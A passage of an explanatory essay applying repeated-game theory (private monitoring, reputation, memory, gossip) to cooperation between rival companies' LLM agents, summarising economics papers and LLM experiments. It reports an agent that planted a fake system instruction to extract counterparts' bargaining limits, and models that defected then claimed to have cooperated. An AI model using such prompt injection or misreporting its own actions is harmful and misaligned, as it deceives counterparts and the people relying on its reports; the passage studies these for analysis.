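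Marcin Peski proved a strong result of this kind in 2012. According to Heller, Peski assumes that strategies depend on only a finite number of past rounds, that small random shocks affect each player's preferences in every round, and that signals are rich and sufficiently connected. Under these assumptions, play in every round must be an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the prisoner's dilemma again means mutual defection.

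### Weak evidence and long reviews

Ely and Välimäki's result requires accurate signals, but players can also combine many inaccurate ones. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) gives an example in which a player sees a good signal with probability 0.6 if its partner cooperates and 0.3 if it defects. With these signals, a rule that looks back only one day cannot support cooperation in the invoice game, because the gap between p and q would have to be at least 1/(2 × 0.3), or about 1.67, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

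The evidence is much clearer over a year. A partner that always shares produces about 219 good readings in 365 days, usually give or take 20 or so, while one that never shares produces about 110. An agent that waits until the end of the year to decide whether to punish will almost never confuse the two.

A yearly review also has to stop the partner from sharing for most of the year and then cheating once it is sure to pass. Shared evidence creates this temptation, which is why the agents had to be kept from seeing the payment network's batched notices early. Private evidence makes coordination harder, but it removes the temptation when the signals are independent, because B has no information about how A has read its reports. B doesn't know whether it is passing comfortably or about to fail, and in Sugaya's account this is why it is willing to stick to one action for the whole review.

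This advantage disappears if the signals are correlated. For example, a network outage might sometimes garble both companies' reports. When B receives unusually many clear reports, it can infer that A probably has too. If A has already counted 250 good readings, B can expect to pass the review, so it can withhold for the rest of the year. An unlucky start can be just as harmful, because an agent that expects to fail has no reason to keep sharing.

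Matsushima (2002), in *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts*, gets around this by having each player count an event that becomes more likely when the partner defects but is equally likely under every shared disturbance. An invoice agent might ignore corrupted files, which an outage could explain, and count only intact reports that lack the important field. The partner then learns nothing about its review from outages. Such an event almost always exists if each player's evidence can take enough different values relative to the numbers of possible disturbances and partner actions.

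Matsushima applies this result to secret price cutting, which Stigler considered the main obstacle to collusion. Two firms set prices in secret, and each sees only its own sales, which depend on its rival's price and on whether the market is booming. Matsushima shows that patient firms can sustain full collusion without ever communicating.

Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022) proves the most general folk theorem of this kind for two players. If each player's private evidence can take enough different values, the theorem holds *generically*, meaning for all but exceptional combinations of payoffs and signals. The players don't need to exchange messages or share a source of random numbers. Sugaya's 2011 working paper of the same title covers any number of players, but uses a somewhat different measure of what each can secure alone.

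LLM agents may well satisfy the condition on evidence, because a free-text report contains much more information than a verdict of full or empty. Coordination looks harder. Sugaya's 2012 paper describes the method behind these theorems, which is to build an equilibrium in which players can send each other messages, then replace the messages with actions. A player then communicates through its pattern of cooperation and defection. Two rival developers would have to give their agents the same code for these patterns and the same schedule of reviews, and know how likely each kind of evidence is after each action. Like the earlier folk theorems, Sugaya's theorem doesn't show how the developers would come to match in this way.

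The theorem also assumes that the quality of the evidence stays fixed as patience increases. But agents that interact more often may learn less from each round, as the fast-moving cartels did. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derive an upper limit on how strong players' incentives can be. This limit depends on patience, the precision of the evidence and how much payoffs vary, so extra patience doesn't help if precision falls fast enough.

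### Would this cooperation survive selection?

A company can try out variants of its agent's strategy and keep the ones that earn most. Heller studies how belief-free cooperation fares under this pressure. In the model, members of a large population meet in pairs, more successful strategies spread, and occasionally a small group tries a new strategy. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if such a group always does worse than the rest of the population.

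Suppose everyone in the population forgives 38.3% of empty readings, and a few newcomers withhold every day. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Payoff to | Against a forgiving agent | Against a constant withholder |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiving agent | 1.94 | 0.53 |
| Constant withholder | 1.94 | 1.00 |

The forgiving rule was designed to make an agent's partners indifferent between sending and withholding reports, so the two strategies do equally well against forgiving agents. Against constant withholders, a forgiving agent keeps sending reports and gets none back, so it earns less than another withholder would. Newcomers that withhold therefore earn more on average, whatever their number, and eventually take over.

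Heller proves that no belief-free equilibrium in any game is evolutionarily stable, except those in which players play a one-shot equilibrium every round. Because evolutionary stability is a demanding standard, Heller also introduces a much weaker one. An equilibrium fails this weaker test only if a series of successful invasions can lead from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is the only belief-free equilibrium that passes. According to Heller, constant defectors can directly invade most of the known cooperative equilibria. The argument also extends to equilibria with long reviews, including those in a 2015 draft by Sugaya, and a similar argument applies to Bhaskar and Obara's equilibrium.

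This is consistent with Sugaya's theorem. A lone withholder gains nothing from forgiving agents, so the forgiving rule is still an equilibrium. Withholders gain an advantage only once they meet each other.

Sugaya's theorem is more relevant to companies that design their agents deliberately. If two rivals agreed on a suitable pair of strategies and followed them, neither would have a reason to change. Heller's result matters more when agents adapt to what they earn. If a developer trains an agent purely on its payoffs against a partner that uses the 38.3% rule, every policy gets the same score, so training does not favour reciprocity over constant withholding. The agent's rule can then drift, and once the gap between its p and q falls below 0.617, a partner trained against it will learn to withhold.

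The drift may be slow. When 1% of agents always withhold, they earn only about 0.005 a day more than the others, a difference that ordinary variation in payoffs could easily hide. Heller's model also assumes a large population with random matching, whereas two rival companies may deal only with each other. And developers don't train general-purpose language models only on payoffs in one game, so habits from other training may outweigh such small differences.

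A developer could try to avoid indifference by fixing its agent's gap slightly above the threshold, for example at 0.65. A partner trained against that agent would learn to share every day. But the developer could then earn 3 a day instead of about 2 by letting its own agent withhold, at least until the partner was retrained. The arrangement lasts only if the developer forgoes this gain.

Some forms of cooperation do survive selection. Heller describes earlier work in which cooperation is stable because the players' private signals are strongly correlated, so an agent with a bad reading can expect its partner to have one too. This work includes Kandori's alternative to belief-free equilibrium, in which players strictly prefer to follow their strategies. Two invoice agents could come close to this correlation if both relied on nearly identical verdicts from the same checking service. Communication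 between the players can also support stable cooperation.

The prospects are worse when signals are independent. Heller cites a 2013 result by Sugaya and Takahashi that, generically, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how players observe each other. Since cooperative belief-free equilibria don't survive small changes in how opponents behave, Heller suggests that only defection survives both kinds of change in the prisoner's dilemma. Heller leaves open whether some new mechanism could make cooperation stable when signals are independent. If none exists, firms whose private evidence is only weakly correlated would have to communicate to collude for long, and a ban on communication would be more effective than Matsushima's result suggests.

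## What changes when agents do not know each other's rewards?

So far, each invoice agent has known its partner's payoffs, even when it had poor evidence about its partner's moves. Now suppose each agent can see whether its partner found an error and reported it, but doesn't know how much a report costs the partner's company.

On nine days out of ten, the sender loses 1 by sending a report, as before. On the tenth it loses 5, because the error exposes a part of the company's systems that it has good reason to keep secret. The receiver gains 2 either way. If both agents share every day, each company averages 1.6. If each agent skips the days when it would lose 5, each company averages 1.9, so both companies do better if their agents excuse each other on those days.

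On some days, sending a report hurts an agent more than it helps its partner. Withholding the report on those days isn't defection, but the partner can't tell it from cheating. If agent A retaliates after every missing report, it will sometimes punish B for doing what both companies would want, but if A accepts every excuse, B can withhold whenever it likes. The agents could agree on a quota, such as one unexplained omission in ten days, and B would do best to save its omissions for the days when reporting does more harm than good. But A can set the right quota only if it knows how often those days occur, which is again a fact about B's payoffs.

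An agent may also be unsure of its own payoffs. A company may learn only months later how much money its partner's reports saved, so at first its agent can't tell whether the exchange is worth continuing.

With LLM agents, A may also not know whose instructions B is following. B's behaviour depends on its company's system prompt, its developer's training, and sometimes text that an outsider has slipped into a document or message. If that text causes B to withhold, B's company never decided to cheat, and A's threats won't change anything until someone at the company notices.

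### A small chance of a committed partner

Doubt about a partner can also help cooperation. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed this in a game with visible moves and a known last round, where one player suspects that the other might be committed to tit-for-tat whatever the payoffs.

Suppose the invoice contract lasts two days, and A thinks there is a chance r that B is committed in this way. A selfish agent withholds on day 2. A selfish B also withholds on day 1, because nothing it does that day can get it a report on day 2. Sharing on day 1 loses A 1 that day, but a committed B responds on day 2 with a report worth 2. A therefore expects 1 + 4r from sharing only on day 1 and 2 + 2r from withholding on both days, so it does at least as well by sharing on day 1 if r is at least 1/2.

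In a longer contract, a selfish B has a reason to imitate a committed one. With four days and r = 1/4, a selfish B shares on day 1 a third of the time in equilibrium, so A receives a report with probability 1/2. A report raises A's estimate of the probability that B is committed from 1/4 to 1/2, which is just enough to make further sharing worthwhile. A is therefore willing to share on day 1, even though B is probably selfish.

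Working back from the last day in this way, we find that the chance A needs halves with every two days added to the contract. For a 20-day contract, it is 1/1024, or about 0.1%. If the actual chance is 10%, there is an equilibrium in which both agents always share until eight days are left, however long the contract is.

Kreps and colleagues prove a general result. In every equilibrium of the kind they study, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. Three facts drive the proof:

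- If B withholds after a day on which A shared, B reveals that it is selfish, and both withhold from then on.
- If A shares until the first missing report, it risks losing only 1 to a selfish B, but it gains 1 a day from a committed one.
- In a long game, A is therefore worth keeping as a partner, and a selfish B does better to imitate tit-for-tat than to take a single day's gain.

Their numerical limits are loose, as they note. For the invoice payoffs and a 10% chance, their formula guarantees only that defection stays within the last 83 days, even in the best equilibria.

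Cooperation can continue even when A knows that B is selfish, as long as B is not sure that A knows. B keeps pretending to be unselfish in the hope that A believes it, and A cooperates because it gains too. So if A's company privately obtained a copy of B's system prompt, the agents could continue exchanging reports. The exchange would break down if the prompt became public, because each agent would then know that the other knew.

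In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory with human players and found that it predicted the players' behavior well.

Friendly preferences are less effective at sustaining cooperation than a commitment to reciprocate. In a second model, Kreps and colleagues suppose that each player sees a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. One equilibrium then has cooperation until the last few rounds, but others have no lasting cooperation. Cooperation also requires doubt on both sides. If everyone knows that A is selfish, A will withhold in the last round. Even a B that prefers mutual sharing would lose by sharing alone, so it withholds too, and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round.

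A developer that wants rivals' agents to cooperate should therefore try to make them suspect that its agent follows a fixed reciprocal rule, which helps more than persuading them that its agent has kind aims. But the first model also requires that agents can see each other's moves. If A misreads one report in twenty, a single missing report no longer proves that B is selfish, so B risks less by cheating occasionally.

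### Learning from shared evidence

When agents don't know how valuable the reports are, they can try to learn this as they go, but a cheat can interfere with what its partner learns. Suppose the companies again get the evening notice and don't know how busy the network is. On a quiet network, 10% of notices are red if both agents share and 50% if one withholds. On a busy network, 50% are red even if both share. After a month in which half the notices were red, A can't tell whether the network is busy or B has been withholding. B could withhold from the start and leave A to conclude that the network is busy.

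In *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010) analyse games in which chance selects a "state of the world" at the start that no player sees. The state can affect the payoffs, the quality of the public evidence, or both. They look for equilibria in which players base their moves only on public evidence and would not want to change strategy even if they discovered the true state. In these equilibria, the players don't need to agree on how likely each state is.

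Such a strategy can still depend on the evidence. The agents might share at first, then follow one plan if the first month's evidence points to a busy network and another if it points to a quiet one. The arrangement can even favour company A in one state and company B in the other.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto prove a folk theorem for this setting. Sufficiently patient players can come close to any outcome that they could have sustained if they had known the state, provided three conditions hold:

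- In every state, the evidence distinguishes one player's cheating from another's, as in Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's earlier theorem.
- For any two states, there is some way of playing that reveals which one is true, even if a single player secretly departs from it.
- In every state, there is room to reward or punish each player separately.

The second condition stops a player from hiding the state. The invoice agents could meet it if the network also published a count of its daily payments, which neither agent can influence. Fudenberg and Yamamoto give an example of a partnership in which the partners don't know how productive their effort is. If they knew, they could reach full efficiency in either state. But because the states are "entangled", the partners can fall short of efficiency in equilibria of this kind, however patient they are. This can happen even though the evidence is good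 enough to reveal the state when no one deviates.

### Learning alone

Without public evidence, each agent has to learn by itself. A may be almost certain that the reports are valuable but not know whether B has learned this too. Yamamoto (2012), in *Individual Learning and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, shows that two players can still maintain cooperation. The method extends belief-free equilibrium by also requiring each player's strategy to be a best reply in every possible state, so neither player has to guess what the other has learned.

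The invoice game shows why this is demanding. With δ = 0.9, 5% misreadings and a report that costs B 1, the forgiving rule keeps B indifferent only if A is 61.7 percentage points more likely to share after a full report than after an empty one. If a report costs B 1.5, the gap has to be 92.6 points. No single gap works for both costs, so an agent that distinguishes only full reports from empty ones can't keep B indifferent without knowing the cost.

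Richer evidence can solve the problem. Suppose A sorts reports into several types, and the mix it sees depends on both B's cost and whether B shares. A can then choose a response to each type that leaves B indifferent between sharing and not sharing at either cost. Yamamoto proves that patient players can do as well as if both had known the state and played a belief-free equilibrium for it, under a condition that ensures each player eventually learns the state from its own signals. In one application, Stigler's problem of secret price cuts, firms that don't know how demand works can still collude, each learning from its own sales, if a mild condition holds.

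But if B's cost does not affect anything A observes, A cannot learn it and the theorem does not help. The strategies also rely on indifference, so they are as fragile as other belief-free equilibria. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's equilibria avoid this weakness because they don't require players to be indifferent.

Both theorems also assume that the players know which states are possible and what evidence each one would produce. Rival developers would find it hard to list these for an LLM agent, because its company can give it almost any instruction in plain language.

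### Bargaining with hidden limits

The largest experiment on LLM agents with hidden rewards is a negotiation competition. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for 451 agents, which completed 180,098 negotiations. PNAS published the study in June 2026, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

Each agent in a round negotiated with every other agent twice in each scenario. In the final round, they negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In the contract negotiations, each side could give way on terms that mattered less to it. An agent knew its own fallback, such as the price at which a used furniture shop would buy or sell the chair, but not its counterpart's. If two agents failed to agree, each scored zero for the chair or 500 out of a possible 3,500 points for a contract.

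These hidden fallbacks create the same ambiguity as a missing report on an expensive day. When a seller refuses to go below 100, the buyer cannot tell whether the seller has a better offer elsewhere or is bluffing.

Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model rate each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness in pursuing the agent's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. Across all negotiations, agents with warmer prompts captured more value for themselves and left their counterparts more satisfied. In the contract negotiations, they also created more total value for the two sides.

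Warmer agents had an advantage because they reached agreement more often. When negotiations ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points in the contract scenarios, while dominant agents earned more points and got better prices. Dominant agents lost part of this gain because more of their negotiations ended without a deal. For example, an agent that gains 30 points in half of its negotiations averages 15, while one that gains 20 points in nine out of ten averages 18.

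The university's press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) describes some of the agents. The creator of an agent called "The Art of the Deal" told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it captured little value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal, and it did well at both. Its aims were as selfish as those of the ruthless agent, so a friendly tone is poor evidence about a partner's payoffs.

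Another agent, "Inject+Voss", got around the hidden limits by sending its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. It promised that it would not see the answers, then used them against the counterparts. Agents that complied were following their opponent's instructions instead of their own company's. "Inject+Voss" was among the best at capturing value, but Vaccaro and colleagues report that it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its place in the competition.

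The study has two important limits as evidence about rival developers' agents. All the agents ran on one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared prompts rather than models. People also chose how warm to make their prompts, so the warm prompts may have been better in other ways too.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result to Axelrod's finding that "nice" strategies do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But Axelrod calls a strategy nice if it never defects first, which has little to do with tone. Bargaining also differs from a repeated dilemma because a deal needs both sides' consent, so a negotiating agent can't impose a bad price on its counterpart. In the invoice game, an agent can take a report and give nothing back, and its partner can respond only on a later day. Offers in a negotiation are also visible to both sides, so there is no hidden action to detect.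 Every negotiation in the competition was a single encounter, so no agent could build up a reputation or punish a counterpart later. The study therefore doesn't show whether warm agents would do well in a long relationship with a partner that secretly cheats.

### When the units change the behaviour

All these models assume that an agent's choices follow from its payoffs. For LLM agents, that is doubtful even when the payoffs are visible. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number. In theory, this should not affect the agents' choices. If all the invoice payoffs were ten times as large, for example, grim trigger would still need a δ of at least 1/2.

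Han and colleagues had five commercial models each play ten-round games against another copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, gave the payoffs as penalties and stated the number of rounds. In the basic version, the penalties were 2 each if both cooperated and 6 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 0 and its partner 10. The researchers multiplied these numbers by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. In all, the agents played 10,000 games.

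The first two columns of figures in the table give each model's lowest and highest average cooperation rate across the ten factors. The last two show how many percentage points more often an agent cooperated when its prompt called it cooperative than when its prompt called it selfish.

| Model | Lowest cooperation | Highest cooperation | Effect of "cooperative" label, all penalties 1 or less | Effect of label, larger penalties |
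|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok changed most, from mostly defecting when the penalties were tiny to cooperating in about nine out of ten moves at its peak. Qwen, however, became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Within every model, the effect of the payoff scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but included an instruction to maximise a reward.

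The labels often had the opposite of the effect they suggest. With very small penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every penalty size. Han and colleagues could not establish why. The interrogation setting may explain it, since a "cooperative" suspect may be one who helps the police by confessing, which is defection in this game. If so, the result may not carry over to prompts about invoices, but a company that could read its rival's system prompt might still predict the wrong behaviour from it.

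In all five models in the study, an agent's next move depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's, though for Claude the difference was modest. Four of the models were somewhat more likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated, while Qwen was less likely to. Each model played only against itself, so the results don't show how it would treat a rival's agent. But if an agent mostly repeats its own last move, its partner has little to gain by retaliating, even if the partner knows the agent's payoffs exactly.

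## What changes when agents cannot tell what others remember?

Suppose the invoice agents can see each other's moves and know each other's payoffs, but neither knows what the other will remember tomorrow. A language model by itself keeps nothing between sessions, so what an LLM agent remembers depends on the memory system its company builds for it.

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) describes one memory design for repeated games. After each round, the model writes a short summary, which is stored in a database that only that player can use. Before later moves, a program searches the database and copies entries that look relevant into the prompt. An agent can lose track of a defection because the summary left it out, the search missed it or someone deleted the entry. Its partner can't see whether any of these happened,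 or which one.

An agent's memory can fall short in several ways:

- it may cover only the last few rounds;
- it may vanish at the end of each session;
- it may hold more or less than the partner believes;
- it may be complete but useless, because the agent doesn't recognise the partner when they meet again.

### How much memory a threat needs

Suppose agent A plays tit-for-tat but keeps its record of the last round only with probability m. When it has no record, it shares. To B, this is the same as a partner that forgives with probability 1 − m, so the threat deters B only if

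2δm ≥ 1, and so m ≥ 1/(2δ).

At δ = 0.9, A must keep its record at least 56% of the time. At δ = 0.5, it must never forget.

Forgetting also helps in the same way as forgiving when evidence is poor. If agents misread one report in twenty, an agent that loses 38% of its records is as effective at ending feuds as one that deliberately forgives 38% of empty readings.

This depends on what the agent does when it has no record. If it withholds instead of sharing, B's incentive stays the same, because a report from B today still raises the chance of a report from A tomorrow by m. But two honest agents that share by default never stop cooperating, while two that withhold by default soon do. When one of them loses its record, it withholds, its partner retaliates, and neither has any reason to start sharing again. With m = 0.9, the chance that an agent shares falls to 35% by day 11 and keeps falling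 towards zero.

Wiping memory on a schedule is worse for cooperation than losing it at random. If both companies clear their agents' records every Friday night, nothing that happens on Monday can depend on the week before. Every Friday is therefore a last day, and cooperation unravels as it did under the 20-day contract. Doubt about the partner's type helps less here because a working week is so short.

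### Seeming to remember

B can't observe m, so its decision depends on its belief about m. If A keeps only 20% of its records but B believes the figure is 70%, B shares every day. A then never has to retaliate, so nothing corrects B's mistake. A forgetful agent therefore gains by seeming to remember, for example by mentioning a detail from an earlier report whenever it has one. A perfect memory doesn't protect an agent if its partner thinks the agent forgets.

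The figure of 56% assumes that A's memory fails independently each day. But suppose A either keeps every record or keeps none, and B doesn't know which. B can now find out by withholding once and sharing the next day. The test gains B 1 immediately. If A remembers, B loses 2 the next day, worth 1.8 today, and the two go back to sharing. If A sends a report anyway, B knows that it can withhold safely from the third day on, which is worth another 8.1. If r is the probability that A remembers, the test is worth

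1 − 1.8r + 8.1(1 − r) = 9.1 − 9.9r.

B will therefore run the test unless it is at least 92% sure that A remembers. B is deterred even if A's memory fails at random on 40% of days, but it will cheat if it sees a 10% chance that A has no memory at all. Companies often make lasting choices about memory, such as whether to keep logs between sessions, so a rival's doubts are likely to be about whether an agent has any memory, rather than about random failures.

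### Short memory and noisy evidence

When agents can see each other's moves, even a short memory supports a wide range of outcomes. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011) prove a folk theorem for strategies with bounded memory that does not rely on messages or shared random draws. Supporting these outcomes is harder when agents have only noisy evidence of each other's moves.

Suppose the agents again rely on the payment network's notices, and each agent's prompt contains only the last 30. They can't play grim trigger, because a red notice from day 1 drops out on day 31 and the agents no longer know they should be punishing. A single stored word would remind them, but an agent that looks only at recent notices has nowhere to store it.

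A limited view of the past can also help agents recover from a misunderstanding. If one agent misreads a notice and both consider their entire history, they may disagree forever about whether a punishment is under way. Considering only the last 30 days gives them a chance to agree again, because the misread notice eventually drops out. This is why economists interested in private evidence have studied finite memory.

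In 2005 Cole and Kocherlakota gave an example in which any limit on memory reduced what players could achieve together. Hörner and Olszewski (2009), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?*, attribute that result to another restriction in the example. They prove that the folk theorem for noisy public evidence still holds when players have finite memory. The theorem also extends to private evidence that is close to public, as when both agents read the same notice and rarely misread it.

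In an earlier draft, *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, Hörner and Olszewski (2006) describe strategies that divide the game into long regular phases and shorter communication phases. In a communication phase, the players use their moves to encode what each should earn in the next regular phase. They can then forget everything earlier. In the draft's proof, the memory the players need grows without limit as δ approaches 1, and Hörner and Olszewski leave open whether a fixed memory length could be enough.

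The draft also requires a shared random draw and evidence that distinguishes every combination of moves. The invoice game has four combinations, so the evidence must take at least four values. A single red or green notice takes only two, so it fails this condition. Separate flags for the two companies give four results and satisfy it.

*An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games* (Pęski, 2012), the result on small payoff shocks that Heller cites, reaches the opposite conclusion. Pęski defines the memory limit as a player's ability to sort all possible histories into only a finite number of classes at each date, whereas Heller's summary describes it as a finite number of past rounds. There are infinitely many possible private signals, with no sharp break between those that suggest one thing about the partner and those that suggest another.

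To see why cooperation fails, suppose A labels each of B's reports "fine" or "suspicious" and remembers only the label. Some reports labeled "fine" are almost identical to others labeled "suspicious". A has almost the same beliefs about B after either one, so sharing tomorrow is almost equally attractive. But if the label affects what A does, A must sometimes share after "fine" and withhold after "suspicious".

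Suppose the effort of writing a report varies slightly from day to day, and A follows the label both when sharing takes 0.05 less effort than usual and when it takes 0.02 less. If A is right to withhold after the borderline suspicious report even when sharing takes 0.05 less effort, then sharing at the usual effort must leave it at least 0.05 worse off than withholding. After the borderline fine report, sharing at the usual effort must leave it almost as much worse off, say by 0.049. So on a day when sharing takes only 0.02 less effort, A loses 0.029 by sharing, although the rule is to share after a fine report. Any rule that depends on the label leads to the same contradiction, so in equilibrium the agents ignore the past and therefore never share.

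The argument holds for any δ, so patience doesn't help. It also doesn't require bad evidence, since signals that satisfy Pęski's assumption can be arbitrarily close to any finite set of signals.

| | Hörner and Olszewski | Pęski |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A finite set of results that both players see alike, or nearly so | An infinite variety of private signals that shade into one another |
| Payoffs | No random shocks | Small random shocks every round |
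| Memory | The last T rounds, with T as long as patience requires | A finite number of classes of history |
| Result | Folk theorem | A one-shot equilibrium every round |

Two invoice agents that store verdicts from the same checking service are closer to the first column, while agents that judge free-text reports themselves and store a one-line summary are closer to the second. Free text helped in Sugaya's theorem because it gave players more evidence, but an agent with a coarse memory can't use the extra detail. Pęski also proves an approximate version of his result for a limited number of signals. In that version, play gets closer to the one-shot equilibrium as memory shrinks or as the differences between neighboring signals get smaller.

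The result depends on all three assumptions, and on when the agent compresses its evidence. In a variant of the model, the player learns the latest signal and the next round's payoff shock at the same time and processes them together, so its next move can depend on that signal but not on anything older. A company might therefore do better to give its agent yesterday's full report alongside today's costs than to give it only a label.

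### Partners who do not recognise each other

On a large network, an agent may meet a different partner each day and have no way to tell whether they have met before, so it can't single out an agent that cheated it for retaliation. Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation can still be an equilibrium if each agent shares until someone withholds from it, and from then on withholds from every partner it meets. A single defection then spreads through the population until it comes back to the agent that started it.

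Suppose 100 invoice agents meet in new random pairs every day, and one of them starts withholding. Two agents withhold on day 2 and usually four on day 3. About half withhold by day 7, and almost all by day 10. At δ = 0.9, the first agent to withhold gains about 4.0 during the first week and loses about 4.5 afterwards, so it ends up slightly worse off. The threat of this spread deters withholding only if δ is at least about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for two agents that always meet each other.

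The victims must also be willing to spread the punishment. An agent that shares for one more day after meeting a defector loses 1 and delays the contagion by less than half a day. In the invoice game, that delay is worth at most about 0.8, so the agent does better by withholding. If a report were worth 3 to its receiver, the delay could be worth about 1.2, and a very patient agent would prefer to keep sharing.

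Mistakes are the other danger, because a misread report can start a contagion of punishment as easily as a real defection can. If each of the 100 agents misreads one report in twenty, about five begin punishing after the first day. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) shows that contagious punishment is less fragile when players use a public random signal to decide when a punishment ends, so that they all return to cooperation together. Cooperation then doesn't require excessive patience, survives small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient. The result may not cover an error rate as high as one in twenty in a population of 100.

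Camera and Casari found that laboratory participants could sustain cooperation even in anonymous groups, and that some institutions for monitoring and punishment helped significantly. Most participants punished selectively rather than punishing everyone.

### Records that follow the agent

Agents can punish selectively if each has a record that strangers can check. *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a large population in which members come and go and each record lists only its owner's past actions.

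Such a record has a flaw, which the invoice game illustrates. Suppose A meets B, whose record shows that it has cheated. A should withhold, but doing so adds a defection to A's own record, where it looks the same as cheating. Let R be the future value to A of having today's entry show that it shared. A will share with honest partners only if R is at least 1, and withhold from cheats only if R is at most 1. Both conditions hold only when R is exactly 1, and A is then indifferent between sharing and withholding.

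Clark and colleagues prove that if payoffs are *submodular*, cooperation is impossible in any equilibrium where players strictly prefer their moves. Submodular here means that defecting gains at least as much against a cooperator as against a defector. In the invoice game, it gains 1 against both. If an agent instead lost 2 by sharing with a withholder, perhaps because an untrustworthy partner might misuse the report, the problem would disappear. With R at 1.5, for example, A would share with honest agents and withhold from cheats. *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* (2020), by Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, shows that strategies that tolerate some recorded defections can support stable cooperation when defecting gains sufficiently more against a defector than against a cooperator.

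Another solution is to record more information. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky show that a wider range of behaviour is possible when updates to a player's record can depend on both players' actions. The record can then show whether an agent withheld from an honest partner or from a cheat.

None of these records helps if the owner can discard a bad one. The 2019 draft shows that letting players erase their records also rules out cooperation in strict equilibrium. If strangers trust agents with blank records, a company could cheat, retire its agent and return under a new name, but distrusting blank records would also hurt honest newcomers. A signature on an agent card proves who issued the card, but it doesn't stop the same company from registering another agent.

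### Gossip among language models

Agents can also build reputations by telling each other what happened. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with eight language models playing a *donation game*. In each round one agent, the donor, can give up an amount c so that its partner, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. Donors and recipients then swap roles and change partners. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never give anything back to its donor.

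If everyone can see the whole history, agents can donate only to partners that have never defected. A donor then gives up c in this round to receive b in the next, so cooperation is an equilibrium when δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/b. With c = 1 and b = 2, the threshold is again 1/2. Zhu and colleagues show that the same condition is enough when only the recipient sees the donor's move, provided recipients report it truthfully to everyone.

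They find that without gossip, universal defection is the only equilibrium. This is compatible with Ellison's result because agents who never meet twice in an open-ended game need an endless supply of new partners, so defection can keep spreading without ever coming back to the agent that started it.

In the experiment, δ was 0.99 and each agent had instructions to pursue its own interest. After each encounter, the recipient could broadcast a message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent in a population ran on the same model.

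| Model | Donations without gossip | Donations with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, but the lower figures are uncertain. Each is an average over five runs, and the standard errors for Qwen and Gemini exceed 20 percentage points. The runs were also short, with only four donation decisions per agent, although the researchers presented the game as open-ended.

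The models Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models followed the incentives more closely than the chat models did. They never donated without gossip and mostly refused when the game had a known last round, even with gossip. Some chat models kept donating in both cases, although it didn't benefit them. Reasoning models also tended to criticise defectors openly, while chat models mostly described them in neutral terms.

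The theory offers less protection against false reports. If recipients lie, or if donors ignore what they hear, universal defection is again an equilibrium. A recipient that will never meet the donor again has little direct reason to tell the truth.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the pair. The ordinary agents compared the public messages with their own experience and gradually stopped donating to the pair. In another test, donors could misreport their own moves. Strong reasoning models stayed mostly honest and cooperative, while some weaker models defected and claimed to have cooperated, which eventually lowered their own payoffs.

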